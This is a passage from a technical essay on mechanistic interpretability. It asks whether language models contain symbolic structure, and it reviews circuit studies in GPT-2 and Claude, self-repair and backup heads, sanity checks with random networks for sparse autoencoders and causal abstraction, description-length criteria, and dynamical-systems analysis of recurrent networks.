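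A researcher could test for such relations directly by running a model on "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog", then combining the SAE's reconstruction from the first run with the residue from the second. If the model answered that the cat was chasing the dog, and a residue of the same size from an unrelated sentence had no such effect, the dark matter would contain information about which animal was chasing which. The researcher could then check whether the difference between the two residues also reversed the roles in a sentence about a horse and a goat. If it did, the dark matter would contain something like a general role, which is closer to classical structure than anything in the dictionary.

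## Do circuits divide into separate working parts?

Features describe what a network represents at one moment, while circuits are supposed to explain how it gets from one state to the next. Researchers usually describe circuits as machines whose parts each do a job and pass on the result. The transformer's design fits this description because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, which makes the final result a sum of contributions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), repeats the common view that a model therefore breaks down into "relatively independent computational paths".

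Each layer reads what earlier layers have written, so changing what one layer writes can change what later layers write. If circuits have separate parts, the same part could do the same job in many circuits, much as a word does in many sentences. But if a part's job depends on everything around it, there may be nothing stable enough to serve as a symbol or a rule.

### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

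The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". A simple procedure gets this right: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 heads that carry out something like this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes:

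- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
- Induction heads use that information to find the same place from the second "John". (They usually help to continue repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier, they make B more likely after the next A.)
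- S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, work at the final word, "to". They use the record of the repeated name to turn the next class of heads away from John.
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which may stop the model from being overconfident.
- Backup name mover heads take over when the name movers stop working.

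Wang and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. On average, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, the difference was still 87% as large. However, the circuit's 26 heads cannot do the task alone, because the model also needs its MLP layers, which the researchers left running.

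The circuit has some of the flexibility of a classical system. The name movers copy whichever name they attend to. In a test on a thousand samples, each name mover had the name it received among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers both the repeated name and its earlier position, and the position has the greater effect. The position works as a pointer, so the mechanism doesn't need a separate rule for each name.

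But the circuit mostly tracks repetition and doesn't seem to represent who is giving something to whom. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary having a good day, so that both names occurred twice before the model chose between them. The model now preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model made this mistake only 0.4% of the time. The sentence about Mary should not mislead a system that had bound John to the role of giver. GPT-2 still chose correctly about three quarters of the time, so it must use more than a count of repeated names.

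### From Dallas to Austin

A single attention head can perform many unrelated functions, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits out of features. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLP layers with sparsely active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one.

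They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features affect one another on a single prompt. The weight of each connection is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its link to the second. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a link of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1 to that feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 0.8, the total is 1.8. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold fixed both the attention patterns and the scaling that keeps activity within a normal range.

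*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which it could do by memorising the connection or by working out the state first. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

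To check this in the original model, the researchers forced groups of features to negative values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" did the opposite, so these two steps are at least partly separate. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate variable for the state, and that later steps can work with different values of it. Swapping in some places that weren't US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention, so the variable may not take all values equally easily.

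Addition also divides into parts. For 36 + 59, some features promote answers of about the right size, while another detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. These separate paths don't follow the school procedure of adding column by column and carrying, so a computation can be modular without being the symbolic procedure a person would use.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes and acknowledged that this sample was biased. The other prompts might involve mechanisms that don't divide neatly, or the tool might have failed to find the division.

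Error nodes, which represent what the transcoder missed, account for some of the gaps. They can affect later features but have no incoming connections, so the graph cannot show what produced them. In the smaller model that Ameisen and colleagues tested, features supplied about 80% of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, and error nodes supplied the rest. Without the corrections from error nodes, the imitation's most likely next word matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts.

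More important for this question, fixing the attention patterns means that an attribution graph shows what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it from there. In GPT-2's circuit, the S-inhibition heads make the model choose Mary over John by changing where the name movers attend, and an attribution graph would miss this step. It would also miss much of the binding that Feng and Steinhardt studied, which works by matching identifiers, if attention does the matching.

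### Logical circuits in superposition

Separate features could still interact tidily even if each neuron took part in many computations. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that this is possible for sparse Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logical operations, such as AND and OR, on values of 0 or 1. It is sparse if only a few of the values are 1 at each step.

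The simplest way to compute "Texas AND capital" is to have one neuron add the two features, subtract 1, and apply a ReLU. But doing this for every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. The neuron adds up the active features in its subset, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. To compute whether "Texas" and "capital" are both present, the network averages all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If "Texas" and "capital" are the only active features, every neuron outputs 1, so the average is 1. If only "Texas" and "rhyme" are active, a neuron outputs 1 only if its subset also includes "rhyme". If one of the 20 does, the average is 0.05. The error is small because few features are active at once. The same neurons can also be used for many other pairs.

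Small errors could build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues place an error-correcting layer after each layer of logic. They prove that a network with layers of *d* neurons can emulate a sparse circuit with about *d*^1.5 values at each step, for all but a negligible fraction of suitable inputs. By this formula, layers of 10,000 neurons could handle about a million values at each step.

However, the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be enormous. One construction for a single layer includes the logarithm of the number of features raised to the eighth power, which is over a billion for a million features. The proof therefore shows what is possible as networks grow, but not that current language models work this way. It also assumes that features are sparse and either on or off.

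If a network worked this way, its neurons would overlap completely but its logical operations would remain distinct. A classical computer running for a fixed number of steps can be written as a Boolean circuit, so overlapping neurons don't rule out a symbolic program. They don't make one likely either, because many Boolean circuits have no reusable symbols or roles.

The same theory gives a reason to doubt that some apparent parts are real. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear probe can read off the AND of any pair of features even from a random layer, if the layer is wide enough. A researcher could therefore find "Texas AND capital" in such a layer even if the network had never learned to use it.

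### Backup heads

To check whether they had found all the name movers in GPT-2, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew of at once. They expected the model to fail, but the difference between the names' logits fell by only 5% because other heads were now supplying the answer. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers, although only four had closely resembled name movers before the ablation. One of the others seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

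A circuit that performs well may still be incomplete. If a model has two routes to the answer and needs only one, a circuit containing either one can pass a performance test. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The two behaved similarly when the removed heads were random or made up a whole class. But a search for the worst combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 87% of the model's original score. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

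### Direct and total effects

Backup heads can make an important component look unimportant. The total effect of ablating a component is the change in the model's output when everything downstream can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the model's output when every other component keeps its original output. The indirect effect is the change that comes through the other components.

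Suppose a name mover adds 3 to Mary's lead over John, a minor head adds 0.5, and a backup head adds nothing, so Mary leads by 3.5. If we ablate the name mover, the backup head then adds 2.8, and the lead falls only to 3.3. If we ablate the minor head instead, nothing replaces it, and the lead falls to 3.

| Head ablated | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | −3 | −0.2 |
| Minor head | −0.5 | −0.5 |

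Ranking the heads by ablation alone would make the minor head look more important, even though the name mover supplied most of the answer in the normal run. Self-repair is the total effect minus the direct effect, so for the name mover it is −0.2 − (−3) = 2.8. Ablating the name mover and its backup together would show the full loss of 3.

Direct effects can also mislead. Measuring what S-inhibition heads write directly to the output misses their main role, which is to change what the name mover heads attend to. The two measures capture different kinds of importance, and neither captures every kind.

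### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Such compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

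McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, layer 20 promoted the answer more strongly. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads. Late MLP layers also compensated. These layers normally lower the score of the most likely word, and they lowered it less when the attention layer no longer promoted it. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score for ablations in the middle of the network.

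This result partly supports the idea of separate parts. In the examples tested, most other attention layers hardly changed their effect on the answer, so the damage didn't spread through the whole network. But the measurements covered only whole layers and their direct effects on one word, so they could not show whether layer 20 had also replaced features that layer 18 normally supplies to other computations.

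### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined individual heads on ordinary text rather than on a narrow task. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model calculates its logits. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. Ablating the head leaves 9.5, and if normalisation then enlarges this by 2%, the logit is 9.69. It has fallen by 0.31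 instead of 0.5, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda could isolate this effect in a head with nothing after it except normalisation. They roughly estimated that, across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They concluded that some self-repair is a side effect of putting a network into a state it would never normally reach. Researchers can reduce the problem by holding the normalisation factor fixed, or by avoiding ablations that set a head's output to zero.

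Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. If a head adds 1 to the logit of a word and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed from prompt to prompt. On the tokens where repair was greatest for one head in a small model, no neuron was among the top ten contributors more than 16% of the time.

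"Backup" may also be the wrong name for GPT-2's spare name movers, because Rushing and Nanda observed them moving names in ordinary text. When the researchers gave these heads the input that the regular name movers normally receive, the heads began to move names on the original task too. One explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that successive layers improve a guess at the next word. But they note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have replacements, which is evidence against applying the hypothesis everywhere.

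### Layers that undo earlier work

Ablation is unnatural, so its results may be poor evidence of how a model normally runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found partial cancellation without ablating anything. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer before it. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Layers further apart showed no such tendency.

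The pattern developed during training. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction, which is good evidence that it responds to the earlier layer. Layers cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers propose features and the next layer rejects the unsuitable ones. The measurements are stronger evidence for the cancellation than for this explanation, because the part of a vector that a layer removes need not represent an unsuitable feature.

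GPT-2 has backup heads but was one of the two families without this pattern, so the correction and the backups seem to be different phenomena. The correction also makes parts harder to identify, because a feature found in one layer's output may be mostly gone after the next layer. Finding the feature therefore does not show that it contributed to the answer.

### Would a symbolic machine pass these tests?

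Redundancy is weak evidence against the view that a network uses symbols. A computer can store a file on two disks and read the second when the first fails. Removing one disk would hardly change what the computer did, but the file would still consist of symbols. A computer can also send a job to whichever processor is free, so the same operation can happen in different places. Backup heads do undermine the assumption that each function has one location, and the practice of measuring importance by ablating one component at a time.

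Components whose roles overlap or change with context are a more serious problem, because classical structure requires a part to make roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. Reusing a part for different purposes doesn't by itself violate this requirement. A computer's adder performs the same operation whether it is calculating a price or a memory address. The name movers likewise perform the same operation when they copy "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another.

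Induction heads are a less clear case. They usually help to predict the next word in a repeated sequence, but in the name circuit they supply the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues didn't establish how the heads do this. The heads might produce one signal that later components use in two ways, which would be compatible with a fixed contribution, or they might perform different operations in the two contexts. To test this, a researcher could patch an induction head's output from ordinary repeated text into the name task, with the repeated items in the same positions. If the name movers still attended less to the repeated name, the head would probably be supplying the same signal in both contexts.

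Features can change roles too. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas circuit usually responds to text about law and government in Texas, but the legal part of its meaning had little to do with finding the capital. Lindsey and colleagues regard the feature's meaning as consistent, with different aspects mattering in different contexts. That view is compatible with approximate constancy, but the feature is a poor match for a symbol that simply means "Texas". The transcoder might also have combined a general Texas feature with a legal one, as sparse autoencoders sometimes do.

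The neurons and layers that cancel the output of earlier layers are harder to fit into a classical account. McGrath and colleagues point out that such a neuron may have no clear meaning in terms of the text, because it responds to the model's own computation. A symbolic program can also revise a provisional result, but it would normally replace one value with another. The cancellation in language models is partial, and its strength depends on how strongly the earlier layer acted. Smolensky's view that symbols only approximate a network's behaviour fits this better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's view does.

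A defender of separate parts could reply that heads, neurons and layers are the wrong parts to examine. Hänni and colleagues' construction shows that distinct operations can exist even when every neuron takes part in many of them. The reply is reasonable for the Dallas circuit, where researchers could replace one state with another and predict the new answer. It is much weaker for a circuit that no one has identified, because any amount of overlap would be compatible with some undiscovered set of separate parts.

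## How can found structure be told from imposed structure?

Researchers can also find parts that aren't there, because methods such as sparse autoencoders return parts from almost any network. Researchers have tried these methods on random networks and with partly random dictionaries to see how much of the apparent success depends on learning.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. The first version was the model before any training. In the second, they replaced every trained weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they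 fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token repeated.

They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary. A language model described each latent from texts that activated it. It then saw texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correct marking ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

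A random network can produce meaningful latents because its input is already structured. Suppose a token's vector is a₁w₁ + a₂w₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives a₁(Ww₁) + a₂(Ww₂). The two activities are the same but lie along new directions, and an SAE may be able to find them. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more.

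The latents of random networks were simpler, however. Many responded to just one word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A latent that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

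So the experiment shows only that a good average interpretability score is not evidence that a dictionary has found something the network learned. Trained networks may still have meaningful features. This matters for classical structure because text is already divided into words, so even a random network can produce a dictionary with separate entries for many words, which looks like a set of symbols.

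### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. In one baseline, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights and trained the directions and activation thresholds. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

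The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents in each dictionary and about 160 active at a time. Concept detection measures how well a single latent can identify a concept such as a review's sentiment, and guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
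|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model's descriptions were also about as accurate for the soft-frozen dictionary (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). But no single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Their headline comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across three layers in two models, trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of concept detection and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

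The editing scores also make the baselines look better than they are. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. One failed dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The 0.55 for random directions is only slightly higher.

The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds, because its directions could move a long way towards real features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The dictionary's success therefore mainly shows that the tests tolerate inaccurate directions.

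Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more damaging, because they knew the true features. They built activation vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at once, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found only 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong features, even when true ones exist.

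### Matching a network to an algorithm

A list of parts reveals little about how a network uses them. Causal abstraction is a theory for testing the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers write down an algorithm and identify the part of the network's activity that they think holds each variable. They then change a variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the two should still give the same output.

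For example, suppose a network receives four items and has to answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm for this has three variables:

- L is true if the first two items match.
- R is true if the last two items match.
- O, the answer, is "yes" if L and R have the same value.

For "cat, cat, dog, horse", L is true and R is false, so the answer is "no". For "cat, dog, goat, goat", L is false and R is true, so the answer is also "no". We then run the algorithm on the first list but replace L with its value from the second. L and R are now both false, so the answer becomes "yes". We make the same replacement in the network by copying the activity that we think holds L from its run on the second list into its run on the first. If the network also answers "yes", which it did for neither list alone, this is good evidence that we have found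 L.

The method can also distinguish between algorithms. A rival algorithm might store the first item and do everything else in one later step. Suppose the second list begins "goat, goat". L is true for both lists, so copying it should not change the answer. But copying the first item would turn the first list into "goat, cat, dog, horse", in which neither pair matches, and the answer would become "yes".

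A network might not store L in its own set of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to translate the activation vector into new coordinates, then swap some of the coordinates and translate back. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The map is usually linear, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions, but the theory doesn't require linearity.

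### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that some alignment map will perfectly match a network to any algorithm for the task it performs, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
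3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

An unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. Since every input produces different activity, the map can recover the input from that activity and calculate L, or any other variable. After a swap, it can output a network state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce each answer. The proof covers swaps that use values from real inputs, the kind researchers normally make.

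Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In a small network for the four-item task, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that L and R were no longer easy to find there. Nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, and even reached over 80% agreement in a network with random weights. In practice, though, their agreement stayed around 50% for an algorithm that stores the first item. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small.

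They also used the task of choosing between two names, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded which name was the one to repeat. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to random models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task but could still be matched to an algorithm that solves it. With linear maps, agreement with the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

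This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that a network has classical structure, because the algorithms that fit would include both one that assigns items to roles and one that looks up each answer in a table. Sutter and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that many algorithms can match the same network.

Some of that variety is harmless. We could replace L and R with one variable that counts matching pairs, and answer "no" when the count is one. If a network stores L and R separately, swapping both will also swap the count, so both algorithms fit, and they describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. The variety is harmful only when the algorithms give incompatible accounts of what the network does, as a rule and a table do.

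### What a linear map assumes

Restricting the map to linear operations makes the claim testable, because a linear map can add little computation of its own. Suppose each of the two items is 0 or 1. For any weighted sum of the items, the results for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). So no weighted sum can be higher for both matching pairs than for both mismatched ones. If a direction inside the network does separate matches from mismatches, a nonlinear computation has taken place before that point.

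That computation need not be learned, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear probe can read combinations of features from a wide random layer. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a linear map sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so the map may have supplied part of the answer.

Restricting the map to linear ones also assumes that the network's code is linear. A linear map would have missed the onion code that Csordás and colleagues found in their smallest recurrent networks, which encoded a symbol's position in the magnitude of its representation. They found this code with a nonlinear procedure that had a simple form, was chosen to fit a specific hypothesis, and could have failed. Researchers can therefore allow nonlinear codes without allowing every nonlinear map, if they state the form of the code in advance.

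### Unfamiliar cases and random controls

Another safeguard is to test a map on cases it could not have memorised. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but agreement was low when the test names had not appeared in training. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. Zhang and McCoy's test of nouns in missing roles used the same principle.

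Held-out cases rule out memorisation but not a map that has itself learned to solve the task. If trained on enough names, a large nonlinear map might learn to recognise repetition in general. It would then succeed on new names even if the network never computed which name was repeated.

New interventions can help with this only if they differ enough from the ones used to train the map. More swaps of the same kind may not be enough, because the proof already covers every combination of them. A better test would be to ask the network a different question. Suppose researchers train a map to change who is chasing whom in "the dog chases the cat", using only the question "who is chasing?" They could apply the same change and ask "who is running away?" If the map has found a variable that the network uses for both answers, the second answer should change too. There would be no reason to expect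 this if the map merely selects states that produce the right answer to the first question.

Random controls are the simplest safeguard, and they would have immediately shown the problem with the nonlinear maps. They also give some support to the linear maps in the name task, which worked well only after training. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with several random seeds, and comparing them on each measure separately. But a control can only show that a score is uninformative. A random network and a trained one may get the same score for different reasons, as the entropy of their latents showed.

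### Counting the bits

One could also penalize an explanation for its complexity. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest total bits to state and to correct its errors. If the alignment map counts as part of the explanation, a map that works as a table can add many bits to that total. A linear map for a layer of 16 units has 256 numbers, or 2,048 bits at 8 bits each. A table that stores the value of one yes-or-no variable for each of 10,000 inputs needs at least 10,000 bits if the values follow no pattern.

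*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. In this framework, an explanation assigns a meaning to each component of a diagram of the network. Each meaning must agree with what the component does, and the meanings of the parts and their arrangement must give the meaning of the whole. The goal is to find the least complex explanation that is accurate enough for the user's purpose. An explanation's complexity includes the complexity of the components, of the wiring between them, and of relating the components to human concepts.

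They illustrate the first two bit counts with a classifier that takes 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram.

| Description | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided block | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share a stage | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

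The separate parts give the shortest description, but if each box or wire took more than about 75 bits to describe, the undivided block would be shorter. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bits they assign to each is arbitrary. They also show that a simpler diagram improves the explanation only if it saves more bits than it adds to the description of how components relate to human concepts. Nobody knows how to measure the length of that second description. They can guarantee the improvement by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical representations, but choosing that code already assumes the improvement. They have not tested the framework on a trained network.

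Even so, description length helps with the question of classical structure because reusing parts makes a description shorter. In the earlier example of ten animals chasing one another, each animal has a vector of ten numbers and each role has a vector of two. The tensor product description needs 104 numbers plus a rule for combining them, while the rival description needs 1,800 numbers for its ninety grids.

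The shortest description of a network's behaviour may be wrong about how the network works. A rule describes the behaviour of both of Evans's speakers more briefly, although one of them only memorised separate facts. Gauderis and colleagues allow researchers to simplify a diagram in ways that preserve only the network's overall behaviour. Such a simplification could replace the memorised facts with a rule that this speaker never learned. Requiring the simplified diagram to reproduce each original component would prevent this, but it would also exclude mechanisms that are spread across several components.

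## Can a network be understood as a dynamical system?

The algorithms that researchers match to networks have separate variables and steps. A network can also be described without these, as a dynamical system, in which the current state and the input determine how the state changes next. Researchers treat the network's whole state as a single point in a space with one axis per unit, and study how the point moves. Elman did this when he plotted the paths of sentences through his recurrent networks. The slope under a marble similarly determines where it rolls, and someone who knew where the valleys and ridges were could predict where it would stop without dividing the landscape into parts. If networks could be understood in the same way, by learning where their states settle and how they move, interpretability might not need features or circuits, let alone symbols.

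### The steam engine governor

Van Gelder argued in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) that minds may be less like digital computers than like the governor James Watt designed for steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. The engine therefore keeps a nearly constant speed even when its load changes.

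A digital controller could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a new valve setting. The governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine affect each other continuously. Van Gelder concluded that the governor doesn't use representations either. In his view, a pair of equations explains what it does, and adding that the angle of the arms stands for the engine's speed explains nothing further.

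Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, replies that the arms do represent the speed. Watt included them because the valve had no other access to that information, and an angle is a form of it that the linkage can use. The philosopher Anthony Chemero had objected to this kind of reply on the grounds that the equations do all the explaining. Bechtel's answer, which he takes from Nielsen, starts from one of van Gelder's own equations:

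φ″ = (nω)² cos φ sin φ − (g/l) sin φ − rφ′

Here φ is the angle of the arms, φ′ is how fast it is changing, φ″ is its acceleration, and ω is the engine's speed. The other letters stand for the gearing (n), gravity (g), the length of the arms (l) and friction (r). Solving for the speed gives

ω = (1/n) √[(φ″ + (g/l) sin φ + rφ′) / (cos φ sin φ)]

so the movement of the arms fixes the engine's speed exactly. The angle alone does not. If n, g/l and r are all 1, arms at rest at 60 degrees mean a speed of 1.41. Arms passing through 60 degrees at a steady rate of 0.2 mean a speed of 1.57 if they are rising and 1.24 if they are falling.

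Bechtel counts something as a representation if it carries information about a state of affairs and something else uses that information for control. The angle of the governor's arms meets this reasonable standard, as would a direction in a neural network that later layers rely on. But the classical standard is much stronger, and the angle fails it because it has no constituents and the governor contains nothing for it to combine with. So van Gelder was right that control doesn't require symbols, though he was probably wrong to say that the governor has no representations.

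It doesn't follow that thinking can do without representations. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, points out that the Turing machine, the mathematical model of a digital computer, belongs to a precisely defined class, while the governor is only an example. Nobody has said which of the governor's properties a mind should share. Van Gelder also accepted that models of cognition need representations, and suggested that trajectories or attractors (states that nearby states move towards) could serve as them. Eliasmith objects that the governor's arms should also have counted as representations under such a broad definition. This is a fair argument against van Gelder, but his suggestion is useful for studying neural networks, because researchers can look for attractors and find out what they represent.

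### Finding where a network settles

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, devised a way to do this for trained recurrent networks. If x is the network's state and F(x) is the velocity at which it is moving, they search for states that minimise half the squared speed:

q(x) = ½‖F(x)‖²

The speed at which a network's state changes is zero only at a fixed point. A search for states that minimize this speed starts from many states that the network passes through as it works. The search can also stop at slow points, where the state barely changes. Slow points matter because a network only has to hold information for as long as its task lasts.

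A simpler method is to run the network until its state stops changing, but this finds only stable fixed points. Running it backwards in time finds the points that repel the state in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others, like a mountain pass between two valleys.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

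x₁′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂

x₂′ = ½x₁ − x₂

At (1, 1) the velocity is (0, −½), so q is 0.125. The velocity is zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½), so these are the fixed points. To classify them, we linearise the system, replacing the equations near each point with their best linear approximation. Near (0, 0), x₁² is tiny, which leaves x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = ½x₁ − x₂. The eigenvalues of this linear system, which are the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink, are about 0.37 and −1.37. A displacement along one direction therefore doubles about every 1.9 units of time, while a displacement along another dies away, which makes (0, 0) a saddle. At the other two points every small displacement dies away, so both are stable, and the saddle lies between them.

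### A three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must hold the sign of that input's latest pulse while ignoring pulses on the other two. There are eight possible memories.

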